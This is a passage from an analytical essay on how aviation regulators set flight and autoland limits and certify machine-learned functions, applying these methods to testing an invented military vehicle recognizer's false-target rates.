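Flight testing comes last, and Garcia (2026), in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, calls it the "last safety net" and recommends opening the envelope gradually, measuring damping between steps. On light aircraft near their never-exceed speed, the steps are 5 to 10 km/h. At each step the crew makes the structure vibrate, for example by striking the control stick, and accelerometers record how the vibration fades. A strong shake is often safer than a gentle one because it makes the damping easier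 to measure. Crews can also use turbulence to shake the structure, but they may then need several minutes to get a precise figure.

Suppose one vibration in the invented airliner has damping of 6.0% at 350 knots, 5.5% at 365 and 5.0% at 380. A straight line through these points predicts about 4.7% at 390, and a reading close to that would support the model. At 3% the vibration would still die away, but there would be good reason to stop, because damping would be falling much faster than before. The rule prohibits any "large and rapid reduction in damping" near the demonstrated dive speed. If the readings show no clear trend, the FAA wants more test points.

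### Between and beyond the test points

Weight, center of gravity, altitude and speed all affect how an airplane handles. Testing five values of each in every combination would take 625 test points for a single maneuver. Under 14 CFR 25.21, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, a manufacturer can run fewer tests. It can use calculations instead if they are based on test results and equally accurate. It must investigate each probable combination of weight and center of gravity only where compliance "cannot be reasonably inferred" from those it has already investigated.

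Engineers make that inference by finding the worst case and testing it. Under the FAA guide, crews measure the onset of buffeting, a shaking caused by disturbed airflow, with the center of gravity at its forward limit. They test how the airplane maneuvers with the center of gravity at its rear limit. An airplane that passes a test at the worst position should also pass it at every other position between the two limits.

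Going beyond the tested range is allowed too, but only a little way:

- For a heavier version of an existing type, the FAA has accepted takeoff data stretched to 5% above the heaviest weight tested, and data on most handling qualities stretched to 10%. The percentage applies to the weight that crews flew, not to the weight on the certificate.
- Engineers can correct results for engine thrust by up to 5% of the thrust on the day, or further with a detailed analysis.
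- In one test of control forces at high speed, crews can fly between 0 and 2 g and extrapolate to −1 and 2.5 g. If the forces come close to reversing during the test, the crew has to fly the rest of the range.

Other tests also need more evidence when the result is barely acceptable. If an airplane barely passes with its center of gravity slightly inside the limit, the crew should repeat the test at the limit. The FAA prefers flight tests to simulation but accepts simulation when flying would be too dangerous or the conditions too hard to find, as with a system failure in a strong crosswind. Flight data must support the simulator, which has to be more accurate the closer the airplane is to failing the test.

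### What these methods assume

A few test points can support a limit only because engineers know a good deal about what happens between them. They know from established physics which quantities matter and how they combine. For example, air pressure on the structure rises with the square of speed, so going from 390 to 400 knots adds about 5%. They also assume that a small change in speed produces only a small change in the airplane's behavior, and they rely on some warning before failure, such as falling damping, buffeting or a change in the force on the stick. None of this is safe to assume for a recognizer, given how sharply Safdar and colleagues' detector failed just beyond its training distances.

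The assumptions sometimes fail for aircraft too. The FAA guide warns that the combination of highest speed, weight and altitude has not always been the critical one for buffeting, and that problems have sometimes been worst at lower Mach numbers. Crews therefore have to test a range of conditions inside the boundary as well as on it.

Flutter is the harder case because a vibration can persist without either dying away or growing until something breaks. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 747-8F, the airplane had a vibration that sustained itself after a disturbance but stopped growing at a certain size, because some of the forces on the airplane were not proportional to its movement. The FAA still classed this as an instability. Boeing proposed using the outboard ailerons to reduce the vibration, but not to eliminate it.

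Garcia connects such vibrations mainly with looseness in the flight controls, and asks whether a test's outcome could depend on how the vibration began. If so, a crew could shake the wing gently, see the motion fade, and miss a vibration that a harder shake would have set off. The FAA lists the effects of shock waves near the speed of sound among the effects that analysis can't yet handle well, so crews have to look for them in flight.

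The margin beyond the dive speed gives some protection against these surprises, but its size has depended on judgment as well as physics. American regulators required 20% in the mid-1940s. EASA reduced its figure for large airplanes from 20% to 15% in 2005, and light aircraft generally still need 20%. Keeping the margin also requires maintenance. Garcia found that safety orders about flutter in light aircraft overwhelmingly concern control surfaces and their linkages, and that the causes include loose balance weights, worn joints and paint that was too thick. A flutter test applies to the airplane in the condition it was in during the test, so even a careless repaint can invalidate the result.

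## Setting a limit by statistics: automatic landing

Test pilots can approach a flutter speed in small steps because the danger depends mostly on one quantity, airspeed. An automatic landing can fail because several smaller problems, such as a gust, a bend in a radio beam and an awkward load, occur on the same approach. Testers can't find the limit by varying one quantity, so engineers set limits on automatic landing by estimating how often it will fail.

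An automatic landing system lets an airliner land when fog hides the runway. Transmitters near the runway send two radio beams, one marking the runway's centerline and the other a descent path of about 3°, and the autopilot follows both. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the height above the surface. The system raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare), lines the airplane up with the runway and reduces thrust. On many airplanes it also steers along the centerline after touchdown.

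Automatic landing is probably the closest precedent for a recognizer among conventional aircraft functions. Both depend on sensors in surroundings that their makers don't control, and no test program can cover every combination of conditions for either. Unlike a recognizer, though, an automatic landing system follows control rules that engineers wrote, so they can calculate how it will respond.

### What counts as a failed landing

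EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists five bad outcomes with an acceptable probability for each. In the average case, every condition varies as it would in service. In the limit case, one condition stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary.

| Outcome | Average case | Limit case |
|---|---|---|
| Landing short: touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
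| Landing long | 1 in 1 million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Landing off-center: outer wheels more than 21 m from the centerline | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing too hard: load above the structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

These definitions contain some margin. A touchdown at 50 m is on the runway but counts as a failure, and wheels 21 m from the centerline of a 45 m runway still have 1.5 m of pavement beside them. Airlines can apply similar criteria in service. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), requires a successful landing to touch down between 60 and 900 m, among other conditions.

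For years, the American criteria were in the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima for Takeoff, Landing* (1999). Correspondence in FAA (1997) shows that an industry advisory committee reviewed a draft that harmonized them with Europe's. The FAA replaced the 1999 circular in May 2026 with *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which has the same average-case figures as EASA. It also gives figures of 1 in 100,000, but they cover undetected faults in satellite guidance, so EASA's limit case is the better model for setting limits.

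EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) also requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. A manufacturer can't adjust its figures to reflect that crews land automatically only some of the time.

### From a wind model to a probability

Flight testing alone can't establish a failure rate of one in a million, because a system that failed that often would average only one failure per million landings. Manufacturers therefore simulate many landings. For each one, a computer randomly selects a weight, center of gravity, wind, radio beam error and set of equipment tolerances, simulates the approach, and records where and how hard the airplane touches down. Engineers call this a Monte Carlo simulation.

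The random draws have to resemble real conditions, so the authorities publish models that manufacturers may use. One wind model, according to the FAA, draws on a sample of about 2,000 from the worldwide operations of UK airlines. It gives the share of landings at each wind speed and a formula for how wind changes with height:

wind at height z = wind at 10 m × (0.43 × log₁₀ z + 0.57), with z in meters.

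If the headwind is 20 knots at 10 m, it is about 29 knots at 100 m and 11 knots at 1 m. The airplane therefore loses headwind as it descends, and the system has to compensate. The model adds random horizontal gusts with a typical strength of 15% of the wind, or 3 knots in this example.

An agreed wind model can still be wrong. A sample of 2,000 describes ordinary winds well but is weak evidence about winds that occur once in 10,000 landings. The FAA also offers a variant of another model with vertical gusts about 40% weaker, because experience with piloted simulators suggested this was more realistic for landings in very low visibility.

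Uneven terrain before the runway also matters, because it changes the radio altimeter's reading just before the flare. After an examination of several airports, EASA described three features that manufacturers may encounter: a runway with a 0.8% slope, a hilltop runway with a 12.5% slope leading up to it, and a 6 m sea wall 60 m before the runway.

A hypothetical airplane in the FAA circular shows how touchdown data become a probability. It lands 1,500 feet along the runway on average, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. The boundary for landing short is 200 feet (60 m), so the distance from the average to the boundary is

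(1,500 − 200) ÷ 220 = 5.9 standard deviations.

If touchdown points follow a normal curve, the airplane will land short about twice in a billion landings. The boundary for landing long, 2,700 feet, is 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the airplane will land long about once in 40 million landings. Both rates are far lower than the requirement allows.

Small shifts in the average touchdown point can greatly change the probability of landing short. On a 3° descent path, a 6.4 m error in guidance height moves the touchdown point by about 400 feet. If that brings the average back to 1,100 feet, the boundary is only 4.1 standard deviations away and the airplane lands short about once in 46,000 landings, more than 10,000 times as often as before. For an error caused by a satellite fault, the FAA would accept this only if monitoring caught more than half of such errors, which would bring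 the combined probability below 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the normal curve holds far beyond any landing in the test data.

### Checking the simulator in the air

Test crews typically make about 100 real landings to check the simulation. Engineers compare the airplane's path, touchdown point and sink rate with those from simulated landings in matching conditions. Crews also make some landings with deliberate errors, such as approaching 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast, to check that ordinary mistakes aren't hazardous.

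As in manual crosswind tests, crews have to wait for the right wind. They aim to land in the strongest wind the manufacturer wants approved. If that wind never comes, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80% of that wind speed, which is 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind limit. Those landings must show that the system had control to spare, and they must match the simulation. The airplane's weight and center of gravity must be close to the worst combination, and the simulation must still show a margin at 15 knots.

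A validated simulation can also extend results to higher airports, where the air is thinner, but the permitted extension shrinks with height. Landings at sea level can support a flight-manual elevation of 5,500 feet. Landings at 5,000 feet can support 8,000, and landings at 9,000 feet can support only 10,000. From 11,000 feet upward, the manufacturer has to test at the elevation it wants in the manual. This allows more extrapolation than the 5% or 10% that the FAA has accepted for heavier versions of an airplane, but the manufacturer first has to make 10 to 15 landings at the test elevation and show that the simulator reproduces them.

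### A good average can hide a bad edge

Suppose an invented landing system has trouble when the airplane's center of gravity is at its forward limit. That happens on 1 landing in 200, and the system then lands short once in 10,000 landings. On all other landings it does so once in 10 million. The average is

(0.005 × 1/10,000) + (0.995 × 1/10,000,000) = about 0.6 in a million.

The system meets the average requirement of 1 in a million, but with the center of gravity at its forward limit, it fails ten times as often as the limit-case requirement allows. The manufacturer would have to improve the system or prohibit automatic landings with the center of gravity that far forward. EASA expects the analysis to identify any such limits, and engineers can find them by changing one variable in the simulator until the failure rate becomes too high.

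The limit case matters because the average describes a whole fleet, and some operators don't fly in average conditions. An airline whose cabin layout always put the center of gravity at the forward limit would face the 1 in 10,000 risk on every landing. EASA applies similar reasoning to individual airports. Its average figures cover all the runways an airplane might use, but a particular runway's slope and elevation are fixed, so a manufacturer can use the limit-case figures to judge performance there.

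When wind is the variable at its worst value, EASA replaces the limit-case figure with the average figure "factored by" the probability of that wind, which presumably means divided by it. If winds at least that strong occur on 1 landing in 100, the acceptable failure rate at the wind limit would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The higher risk adds little to the fleet's total because such winds are rare, but passengers who land in them still face the full risk.

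### Separate limits for the autopilot and the pilot

An airplane can therefore have several crosswind figures. For the invented airliner from the speed example, they might be as follows:

| Kind of landing | Crosswind | Status in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 knots | Demonstrated value |
| Automatic, in low visibility | 15 knots | Operating limitation |
| Automatic, when the crew can see the runway in time to judge the landing | 20 knots | Operating limitation |

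The 15 knots is realistic, since the FAA describes typical wind limits for automatic landing as at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. EASA, the European regulator, allows the higher figure in the last row when the crew decides at 200 feet or higher whether to continue, and can rely on the view outside to detect a poor approach. The limits without that view must be at least the same 25, 15 and 10 knots.

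The FAA divides the figures differently, putting winds from the statistical analysis in the limitations section and the strongest winds from the flight tests in the procedures section. The limits apply when a crew relies on the system in low visibility. The flight-test winds are listed as demonstrated values, as crosswinds for manual landings are. The agency's specimen manual pages show the format but are a poor guide to real airplanes, because one of them gives a crosswind limit of 5 knots, a third of the typical figure in the circular's main text.

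The table's crosswind figures for manual and automatic landing come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that the autopilot handles crosswinds less well than a pilot. For manual landing, the manufacturer showed that test pilots could land in 27 knots with control to spare. For automatic landing, it had to show a very low failure rate with nobody able to see the runway. It may also have stopped at 15 knots because its customers didn't need more.

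### When a person flies the landing

In some airplanes, the pilot flies through fog by following steering guidance on a head-up display. EASA notes that the limit-case demonstration, which works for automatic landing, is unsuitable for these systems. Instead, the manufacturer can run ten simulated landings in the limiting wind from each of eight compass directions, and no more than 20% of the 80 runs may fail. Elsewhere EASA applies the same 20% limit to go-arounds, in which the pilot abandons the approach and climbs away.

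That is a far weaker standard than 1 in 100,000, even if most of the failures are safe go-arounds. One difficulty is that pilots can't fly a million simulated landings. For the most demanding use of these displays, EASA expects at least 500 simulated landings and 100 real ones. It also expects at least ten pilots of varied experience, each taking an hour's break after no more than eight landings in a row. The FAA typically expects 1,000 simulated landings.

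The invented munition resembles the head-up display more than the autopilot, since an operator sees each label and decides whether to attack. Its makers could estimate the recognizer's false-target rate precisely by running it on a million recorded images. But the rate of wrongful attacks also depends on how often operators accept a wrong label, which only tests with operators can measure.

### Applying the method to a recognizer

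Setting one requirement for the average and another for the limit would transfer well. The invented recognizer described earlier wrongly labeled 1% of civilian vehicles as armored. Suppose 90% of the civilian vehicles in its test were closer than 1.8 km and the rest were between 1.8 and 2.0 km, and it mislabeled 0.5% of the closer group and 5.5% of the farther one. The average is still 1%. If the army required at most 1% on average and 2% at the range limit, the recognizer would pass the first requirement and fail the second, and the makers would have to retrain it or reduce the range limit.

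An army could also adopt EASA's refusal to give credit for infrequent use. The allowance for rare winds would be a bad rule to copy, however, because a high false-target rate in villages is just as dangerous to villagers when the army seldom attacks near them.

An average-case figure requires an agreed description of how often each condition occurs. Automatic landing has the wind model, but recognizer testing has nothing like it. Someone would have to decide what share of the test images should show snow and how many tractors to include for every tank. Makers who chose the mix themselves could get a better average by including fewer difficult scenes. The limit case reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all the other conditions still vary according to the chosen mix.

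Simulation is also harder to validate for the recognizer than for automatic landing. An airplane's response to a gust follows from known physics, and engineers can compare the simulated response with a recorded landing second by second. A simulator for the recognizer would have to produce infrared images that cause the same errors as real ones, but nobody knows in advance which details of an image the recognizer depends on. If simulated and real images of summer farmland caused the same errors, that would be only weak evidence that they would do so for the same fields under snow.

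Each test landing also provides more information than a test of a recognizer. It gives a distance from the boundary, so even 100 successful landings indicate how much room the system has. A recognizer's label is either right or wrong, and its confidence score doesn't reliably measure how close it came to an error, because it can be wrong with high confidence. Its testers would mostly have to count actual errors, which takes many more trials when errors are rare.

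An adversary who reacts to a recognizer's limits makes any average error rate unreliable. A limit-case error rate is more reliable because it applies when a bad condition is present, however often that happens. But EASA's method holds only one variable at its worst value, and an enemy crew can change a vehicle's heat, cover and outline at once. Testing those three conditions singly takes three limit cases, and testing them singly and in every combination takes seven.

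## How aviation regulators treat machine-learned functions

Regulators normally ask the makers of aviation software to write down what it must do, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them, rather than asking how often it will fail. The theory is that a careful enough process leaves few errors. If a neural network takes over part of an automatic landing, engineers can no longer calculate how the system will respond. The usual approval method also stops working, because a network that finds runways in pictures has no section of code for "runway" to trace to a requirement.

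*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes EASA's search for an alternative as among the most ambitious public efforts of its kind. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which is planned, documented work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a model's learning and that the model will perform as required on new data. Most of the evidence comes from the data, the training and the tests instead of the code. EASA wants a learned function to pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

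EASA sorts these systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision. At Level 2, it can also decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement. The invented recognizer would be at Level 1, since an operator decides on every attack. But the level depends on the most a system can do, so a mode in which the munition attacked on its own would put the recognizer at Level 3, even if operators rarely used that mode.

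EASA also restricts how much can depend on a learned component. Aircraft components are graded from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially exclude learned components at A and B, and it is stricter with models trained on unlabeled data. It also excludes models that keep learning in service. A system that lands an airliner in fog would normally be graded A, so a learned component could not yet do that job.

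An army that copied this rule would have to decide how to grade a false target. If it graded an attack on a family car as equivalent to a fatal accident, the rule would probably exclude the recognizer. Makers of conventional systems can sometimes lower a component's grade by adding independent backups, but EASA does not allow this within the learned part.

### A network that finds the runway

Visual landing guidance is a useful test of the scheme because both EASA and the FAA have studied it with the same company, Daedalean. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a system that detects and tracks the runway with cameras and neural networks, then guides the pilot or the autopilot. The FAA's project included flight tests, and its 2022 report raised concerns about the operational design domain and the data, among other things.

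*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets out a design in which the network only marks the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates its uncertainty. Other software calculates the airplane's position from the corners and the camera's calibration. The design also includes checks on whether the corners are geometrically consistent and whether this is the expected runway.

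Those checks are possible because a runway is a rectangle of known size in a known place. The makers of an armored-vehicle recognizer have much less to check against, because a vehicle can appear almost anywhere and at any angle.

Some invented numbers show why the operating conditions matter. Suppose a light airplane has a camera that resolves 50 pixels per degree, and it approaches a runway 30 m wide. The width of the runway in the image is

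width in pixels = 50 × 57.3 × 30 m ÷ distance.

At 3 km the runway is about 29 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 105 m. At 1 km the runway is 86 pixels wide, and the same error changes the distance by 12 m. A network that finds corners equally well at both distances can therefore be much less useful at 3 km. A real system would reduce the error by using all four corners and many images.

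### Writing the domain

The operational design domain is the full set of conditions in which engineers design an automated function to work and show that it does. EASA asks applicants to start with the conditions in which the whole system will operate, such as geography and weather, and refine them into a more detailed domain for the learned component. The component's domain can include properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera.

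Part of the domain for the invented landing system might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted range | Divisions for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.2 to 3.2 km | 6 bands of 500 m |
| Angle from the centerline | Up to 5° left or right | 5 bands of 2° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2° to 4° | 4 bands of 0.5° |
| Light | Dawn, day, dusk, night | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, haze, rain, snow on the ground | 5 |
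| Runway surface | New asphalt, worn asphalt, concrete | 3 |

One range can depend on another. The makers might permit haze only within 1.5 km, because haze makes the runway too faint at longer distances. They can also make the component's domain narrower than the system's, and EASA suggests that they could stop refining the component's domain once the model meets its performance requirements. Test results therefore partly determine the domain. If the network often misplaces the corners in snow, the makers can collect more pictures of snow or remove snow from the domain.

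Removing snow from a machine-learned function's operating domain helps only if something then prevents the function from being used in snow. A pilot can see snow on the ground and obey a limitation about it, but can't judge whether vibration has blurred the camera's image by too many pixels. Conditions like that need an automatic check, so the domain can't simply be copied into a flight manual.

There is also no settled way to choose the conditions. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast their approach for aircraft, which starts from the parameters of the data, with that of self-driving car developers, who build the domain from driving scenarios. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to derive the network's domain from assumptions about the system.

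### Filling the domain with data

EASA ties the data to the domain. Makers have to collect images that cover it, and to check the collection for completeness. One method that EASA describes is to divide the domain into test cells, each a single combination of operating conditions, and count the images in each. The invented domain has

6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 7,200 cells.

If each cell needs 100 images, the makers need 720,000. An airplane on a steady approach at 35 m/s takes 14 seconds to cross one distance band, and a camera recording seven images a second would fill the cell in that time. Since each approach passes through six cells, 1,200 approaches could fill the whole domain. Every image in a given cell might then show the same runway on the same evening, so even 720,000 images could be weak evidence. Requiring ten different runways in each cell would be a better test, and would take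 12,000 approaches.

Each added condition multiplies the work. If the makers realize that worn paint matters and add four grades of wear, they have 28,800 cells. Test pilots can often avoid this by testing the worst case, but nobody can reliably say in advance which combination is worst for a network. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, read EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the domain has no critical gaps, and argue that this is hard to prove with existing methods when there are so many parameters. EASA concedes that judging completeness mostly takes extensive expert work, case by case.

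The makers must also divide the images into separate sets for training, for tuning the model during training, and for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no image in the test set to appear in the other two. Taken literally, that would still allow neighboring frames of one video to be split between the test set and the others, a weakness that probably also raised the scores of Sami and colleagues' vehicle classifier. EASA prefers real images for the test set, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope.

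The images must cover the domain and also occur in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare the images with the expected pattern of use for simple quantities like altitude or time of day. These tests are too shallow for the content of a picture, and EASA admits that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images." This is a serious difficulty for the invented recognizer, because it could learn to rely on the ground around a vehicle, as Shaya's radar network did, even from a dataset with the right mix of ranges, seasons and hours.

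### From test images to real use

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse the model could do in service than in development. One approach uses the number of training images, n, and a measure of the complexity of the type of model, d. This measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that models of that type could label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the error rates is less than

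√[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n].

For a network with a d of 1 million, trained on 10 million images, the formula allows a gap of up to 55 percentage points, which is useless as a guarantee. Reducing that bound to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that for large models these bounds are often too wide without an unreasonable amount of data.

It suggests using bounds from testing instead, which don't depend on the model's complexity. A standard one is √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n], where n is now the number of independent test images. About 23,000 images are enough to limit the gap between the error rates in testing and in service to one percentage point at 99% confidence, so a network that misplaces the corners in 2% of test images would misplace them in less than 3% of images in service.

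The guarantee holds only if the images in service come from the same mix as the test images. Testing the recognizer on 23,000 images of farmland in summer and autumn would not guarantee its performance in January. Even where the guarantee holds, a margin of one percentage point is far larger than the landing criterion of one failure in a million. A landing system can tolerate some bad images by combining many, but an operator may act on a recognizer's label after a few seconds.

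### Unfamiliar pictures inside the domain

EASA requires applicants to specify two kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the operating conditions are still within the domain, and the other checks for input data unlike the data used to develop the model. The second can detect a problem when the first does not. For example, a clear day, an asphalt runway and a distance of 2 km are all within the invented domain, but if construction crews have covered half the runway with white sheeting, the development data may include nothing like it.

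Detecting an unfamiliar image is harder, since nobody listed white sheeting as a condition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate points on a runway, using images from *LARD 2.0* (2026), and broke its internal signals down into simpler components. Some components tracked the structure of the runway, while others tracked the general look of the images. The last stage of the network, which produces the answer, relied almost entirely on the runway components.

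A similar analysis might show whether a recognizer relies on the vehicle or on the field around it. Valentin and colleagues also propose monitoring the internal signals during use, to supplement the other two checks. Their results come from one network, and they describe how to produce this kind of evidence as an open technical problem.

Aviation bodies disagree about how well people must understand a model's inner workings. EASA wants to open the black box "as much as practicable". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most large neural networks, including the runway detector.

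### Draft rules and missing approvals

EASA's concept paper is guidance issued ahead of rules, and EASA says it is not yet definitive. The rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which contains "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

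In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds guidance on Level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments were due by August 12.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce ARP6983/ED-324, a document meant to guide the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

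The FAA has committed itself to less than EASA has. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in 2024, sets out principles and priorities. It gives no dates for any milestone, whereas EASA's roadmap anticipated fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA acknowledged at the time that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

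In a summary of its work for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes learned functions that industry is exploring, including help for aircrew and air traffic controllers. It names none that it has approved. The position by type of function is roughly this:

| Function | Regulatory position |
|---|---|
| Automatic landing by rules that engineers wrote | Approved on many airliners, with operating limitations |
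| Learned visual landing guidance | Studied and flight-tested, which is not an approval |
| Learned assistance or teamwork, component graded C or lower | Open to application in principle; EASA's specific rules are still proposals |
| Learned component graded A or B | Not initially accepted by EASA |
| Model that keeps learning in service | Not accepted under EASA's 2024 guidance |
| Learned system that acts with little or no supervision | Draft guidance only |

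Aviation is therefore a complete model for limiting an airliner's speed or a conventional autopilot, but not for limiting a learned function. Its record comes from systems of a different kind, so it doesn't justify confidence in a recognizer. The drafts are still useful, because an army could adopt some of their requirements before EASA finishes: a written domain, data collected to match it and a model that stays fixed after testing. It could also ask every maker a question that EASA recommends to aviation authorities: "What should the system not be used for?"

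### Military aircraft

Armed forces would need their own rules in any case, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. NATO's airworthiness standard for drones, STANAG 4671, has the same gap because it does not cover non-deterministic flight, meaning flight in which the path is not set in advance or the crew can't predict what the drone will do. US naval researchers have proposed a way to certify autonomous functions, but the proposal does not itself approve any function.

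A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer every time it receives the same image, so the term "non-deterministic" can mislead. The network can still be unpredictable to its crew, because they cannot work out what it will do with an image that nobody has tested.

The exclusion also concerns flight, so it would not necessarily affect the hypothetical recognizer, which only puts labels on a screen. A drone carrying the recognizer could meet STANAG 4671, but its airworthiness certificate would be no evidence about false targets. If the makers used the labels to steer the munition toward a vehicle, the munition's path would depend on the network's output, and the whole aircraft might fall outside the standard.

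## Setting limits for a recognizer

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) compares learned systems with aircraft. It describes an aircraft's performance envelope as a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and a set of permissible weather conditions. Inside the envelope, behavior generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly, and engineers know most of the exceptions. They know from physics, for example, that performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound. For most uses of machine learning, according to the guidebook, no theory can predict where such abrupt changes will occur.

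### The interpolation problem

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to its AI guidebook, estimates that a system acting without continuous human control could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action. Testers cannot try them all, so they have to infer how the system will behave in untested conditions by interpolating between tested ones or extrapolating beyond them. That inference needs a theory of how the system behaves, or at least good evidence that its behavior changes smoothly. Learned models have no such theory, and a small change in their input can cause a large change in their output. The AI guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many of them.

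Weapons testers usually plan a test using design of experiments, in which they spread a limited number of trials across the conditions and fit a statistical model to the results. The Department of Defense warns that these methods tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is, and that they miss the worst failures. It also warns that there may be no clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, because failures can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions.

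Suppose the invented recognizer mislabels tractors between 1.3 and 1.4 km, where a tractor's cab fills about as many pixels as a turret does at other distances. Testers who try it at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 km see no errors. They set a maximum range of 2.0 km, which permits attacks in the one band where the recognizer is dangerous. Any maximum range that excluded that band would also exclude everything beyond it.

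### Does the error rate change smoothly?

The argument combines a claim about single images with one about error rates. A little noise can turn a correct label into a wrong one, but it doesn't follow that the error rate will change abruptly. A slight change in the pictures of 1,000 tractors might make some labels wrong and correct others, so that the share of wrong labels barely moves. A limit depends mainly on that share, which could change smoothly with distance even if individual labels don't.

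Recent experiments give this reply some support. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy fell steadily as the viewing angle moved away from the nearest training angle. Drawing a straight line between the results for gaps of 15° and 45° gives an estimate of 41.5% at 30°, 2.5 points above the measured 39%. But these figures are averages over 40 vehicle types, so they could hide a sudden failure on one type.

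Extrapolation looks much worse than interpolation. Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector scored almost perfectly within its training distances but failed only half a kilometer beyond them, and a tester could not have predicted the failure from that score. Together, the two studies suggest that a limit should stay inside the measured range, and that gaps between measurements are a little less worrying.

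Smoothness might justify interpolating over range or viewing angle, since 1.5 km lies between 1.0 and 2.0 km. It doesn't help with backgrounds or types of vehicle, because no landscape lies between a wheat field and a village in the same sense. Changes of scene were among the most damaging in the radar experiments of 2025 and 2026, and infrared detectors tested by Eker and colleagues scored half as well on footage from one unfamiliar drone dataset as on another.

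A better reply does not depend on smoothness. If testers choose their trials at random from the permitted conditions, the results bound the average error rate there, however irregular the errors are. In the tractor example, the dangerous band covers a fifteenth of the range from 0.5 to 2.0 km. A test at three fixed distances misses it, whereas 299 trials at random distances would put about 20 in the band. The guidebook's argument is therefore much stronger against fixed test points than against random samples. But random sampling needs many trials, and the sample has to resemble the conditions of use.

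Engineers may also be able to set limits by mathematical proof. The Department of Defense notes that formal methods can sometimes calculate a bound on a trained model's worst errors. Engineers must first define the set of inputs that the proof covers. They can define "this image with each pixel up to 2% brighter or darker", but nobody has a mathematical definition of "a tractor in snow".

### Filling the gaps with simulation

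A simulator can generate far more test images than any army could film. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends alternating large simulated samples with small live tests that repeat some of the simulated runs to check whether the results agree. For the invented recognizer, that might mean 10,000 simulated tractors and 50 real ones. The guidebook says simulation complements live testing and should not replace it.

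Heat-transfer equations can predict how warm a tractor's hood gets after an hour's work and how it cools in the rain, but they can't predict how the network will respond to an image of the tractor. The Department of Defense warns that a simulation might omit a real-world feature that people would consider irrelevant but that affects the model's output. One way to check a simulator is principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of images varies. If the simulated images vary very differently from the real ones, the simulator is probably flawed. A close match is weaker evidence that the simulator is sound, because the network could depend on a detail too small to appear among the main components.

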